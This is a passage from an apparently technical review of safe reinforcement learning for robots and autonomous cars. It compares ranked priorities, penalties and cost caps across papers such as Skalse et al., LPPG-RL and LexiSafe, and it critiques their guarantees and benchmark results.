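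Such low penalties have a practical reason. A car that has only begun to learn crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. But all eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably, which does not ensure that the final penalty is realistic.

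The papers in the audit are old, but some newer rewards would do no better. Li and Okhrin's car gains points for arriving and loses points for hitting someone. With the values they chose, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car arrives on more than three trips in eight, even if it hits a pedestrian or cyclist on all the rest. Li and Okhrin also set a separate limit on expected cost, so they did not rely on the reward alone.

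### Learning a ranking by trial and error

A robot can also learn each priority level separately, by keeping an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the total cost expected on level i after taking action a in state s. Each new experience shifts the estimate a little, and because chance affects every experience, the estimates for two equally safe actions almost never match. If both actions have a true risk of 0.02, the robot may estimate 0.0201 for the first and 0.0199 for the second. Under a strict ranking, it would then take the second action without considering distress.

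Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply a slack of τ to the learned estimates. As in the method of Wray and colleagues, the robot keeps only the actions whose estimated top-level cost is within τ of the lowest. It repeats this test on each lower level and picks at random from the remaining actions. It occasionally ignores the ranking and tries any action, so that it keeps learning about all of them.

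After each step, the robot updates its estimates on every level:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Qᵢ(s, a) + α × (cᵢ + γ × min Qᵢ(s′, ·))

Here cᵢ is the cost the robot has just incurred, s′ is the new state and α is the learning rate. The minimum covers only the actions in s′ that pass the test on all higher levels, so the estimates for distress are based on the assumption that the robot will continue to prioritize avoiding death.

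Skalse and colleagues prove that this method learns the correct ranked policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The tolerance τ must also be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. Taken literally, this rules out exact ties, but the proof seems to need only that τ be smaller than every nonzero difference. They call the condition "quite strong" because designers generally cannot know this difference in advance. In the corridor, τ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰, and the robot's estimates would have to be at least that accurate.

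They also prove a weaker result for larger tolerances. The robot's long-run expected cost on each of the top two levels is at most τ/(1 − γ) above that of the best ranked policy. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 10⁻⁹, this allows an additional death probability of 10⁻⁷, twice the whole risk of passing fast. The guarantee does not cover the third level or below, because a small tolerance at the top can admit an action that is much worse on lower levels. If a robot ranks death, injury and distress in that order, the expected cost in distress could be arbitrarily high.

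A second family of algorithms in the same paper adjusts the policy directly. It improves the top level quickly and the lower levels more slowly, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalize any worsening of the top level. At any moment, the robot is optimizing a weighted sum of the levels, with weights that change as it learns, much like the planner of Penlington and colleagues.

Skalse and colleagues tested three of their algorithms on three simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each:

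- On a cart that balances a pole and should stay inside a safe region, all three learned fairly safe policies.
- On a grid with unsafe squares, one of the three was the safest method tested but never reached the goal. The other two earned the most reward of all the methods with constraints or rankings, at about the same level of safety as two of their rivals.
- At a busy road junction, every method caused about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, although they did learn to reach their destination more often.

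Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as a graceful failure, because the robot makes progress on its second objective when the first is too hard. That description is reasonable for many tasks, but a car that cannot learn to avoid collisions should not be learning to cross the junction.

The rival methods solved a different task because they had constraints instead of a ranking. At the junction, one of them had to keep the expected number of collisions at or below one per run, so a car that crashed once on every run would meet the limit. On the cart, the same method could incur a cost of up to 10, while the ranked methods tried to minimize the cost. These tests can show whether the ranked methods learn sensible policies, but not that a ranking is safer than a constraint.

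### Projected gradients

A tolerance has to suit the scale of the costs, which designers may not know in advance. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, avoid it by comparing gradients instead of values. Each priority level i has a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a change to the policy improves that level fastest. A change in direction d makes level i worse if the product gᵢ · d is negative. The method therefore looks for the direction closest to the gradient of the lowest level that satisfies

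gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for every level i

Suppose a policy has two parameters. The gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for comfort is (−1, 1), so following the comfort gradient would reduce safety. The closest direction that does not reduce safety is (0, 1), which improves comfort and leaves safety unchanged, at least for very small steps.

But safety doesn't improve in this direction either, so it could stay poor. The method therefore picks a number N at random before each update and considers only the top N levels. When N is 1, the robot works on safety alone. Qiu and colleagues find the permitted direction with a simple repeated projection, which took 0.93 milliseconds with three levels, compared with at least 18 milliseconds for general-purpose software. With about 100 goals, the speed advantage disappeared.

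The policy provably converges to an optimum, possibly only a local one, if the steps are small enough. The limit on the step size is proportional to the smallest gᵢ · d. In the example, this product is zero for safety, so the guarantee covers no step. The theorem therefore offers little protection where a designer most needs it, when safety and comfort conflict.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a point that moves across a square map. Staying on the map ranks first, avoiding an obstacle second and reaching a goal third. The table gives average scores over ten training runs, where higher is better. The maximum score for staying on the map is 100, and a score of zero for avoiding the obstacle means the point never entered it.

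| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 |
| LPPG without the random N | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPO (Skalse and colleagues) | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPA, another ranking method | 100 | −19 | 714 |

Only the full method learned to avoid the obstacle, and it gave up part of its goal score in the process. The comparison is fairly good because all four methods were given the same ranking, although the results of LPPO and LPA depend on settings that are hard to tune. But under a strict ranking of these averages, LPPG comes last, because 98 is worse than 100 on the top level. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to random exploration and count the task as completed. That is sensible, but it means they judged a strict ranking with a tolerance.

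Their only comparison with a weighted sum had a similar result. A simulated humanoid had to stay upright first, move forward second and save effort third. It moved forward much better with LPPG than with a standard algorithm using default weights, scoring 108 against 62. The weighted sum did slightly better on staying upright, the top priority, scoring 571 against 543. That difference is within the spread of the five runs, and nobody had chosen the default weights to express this ranking, so the test is weak evidence about which approach is safer.

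### Learning from recorded data

All of these robots learn by making mistakes, which is unacceptable if the mistakes kill people. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the robot on recordings instead. In the first phase, the robot learns which recorded actions lead to low safety costs and adjusts its policy towards them. In the second, it adjusts the same policy towards higher reward, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises whenever the estimated safety cost exceeds a budget. The policy has to stay close to the recorded behaviour in both phases, because the recordings don't show what happens after actions that nobody has tried.

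The budget makes this a cap rather than a strict ranking, because policies whose expected cost is within the budget are compared only on reward. A version for several safety costs has a phase and a budget for each cost, in order of priority.

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks against five other methods that learn from recordings, with 250 test runs per task. They report costs as a fraction of the budget, so a policy counts as safe if its average cost is below 1. Averaged over the 12 tasks, their results are:

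| Method | Tasks within the budget | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 12 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 2.45 | 0.52 |

LexiSafe was meant to earn the most reward within the budget, and it did. FISOR, which treats safety as a hard constraint, had a ninth of LexiSafe's safety cost, so someone who wanted the lowest possible cost would choose it. Yang and colleagues consider FISOR too conservative. They treat all costs below the budget as equally acceptable, which few people would do if the cost were the probability of a death.

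The LexiSafe researchers also compared their version for several costs with weighted sums in a driving simulator. LexiSafe reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then increased its reward. When the researchers swapped the two safety costs, it reduced speeding before crashes. None of the weighted sums met the limits reliably, even with weights on crashes as high as 5,000. Theorems that a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe don't guarantee safety if the robot doesn't find an optimal policy. However, LexiSafe adjusted its own multipliers, while the weight on speeding stayed at 1 in every weighted sum. A fairer test would have tuned both weights.

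LexiSafe has a guarantee that its expected cost exceeds the budget by at most ε, given enough data. The amount needed grows in proportion to

T⁴ / ε², where T = 1 / (1 − γ)

and also with the size of the neural network. With the discount factor of 0.995 from the experiments, T is 200. For an ε of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives about 10²⁷ recorded steps even before the other factors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be much too pessimistic. It also assumes that the recordings cover everything the new policy might do.

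A hospital's recordings may well contain no deaths. Every recorded action then has a cost of zero on the top level, so all the actions tie on that level and the robot chooses by injury or distress, ignoring any risk of death.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of a ranking, a penalty and a cap would give all three the same target, such as the lowest achievable collision rate, and the same amount of tuning. None of the three papers on learned rankings does this. Neither do the Safety Gym experiments of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which compare against constrained methods that were not designed for a limit of zero. So far, there is no good evidence that a ranking, a penalty or a cap produces safer robots than the other two when all are equally well tuned.

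The benchmarks also use common events in place of deaths. Their simulated robots incur costs for colliding, entering a forbidden area or moving too fast, which, unlike deaths, happen often enough for a robot to learn from them.

A designer could still apply these methods to events that do happen in training, such as bumps and near misses, and use a separate injury model to calculate the risk of death from them. Training would then not need to include any deaths, but the ranking would be only as reliable as the injury model.
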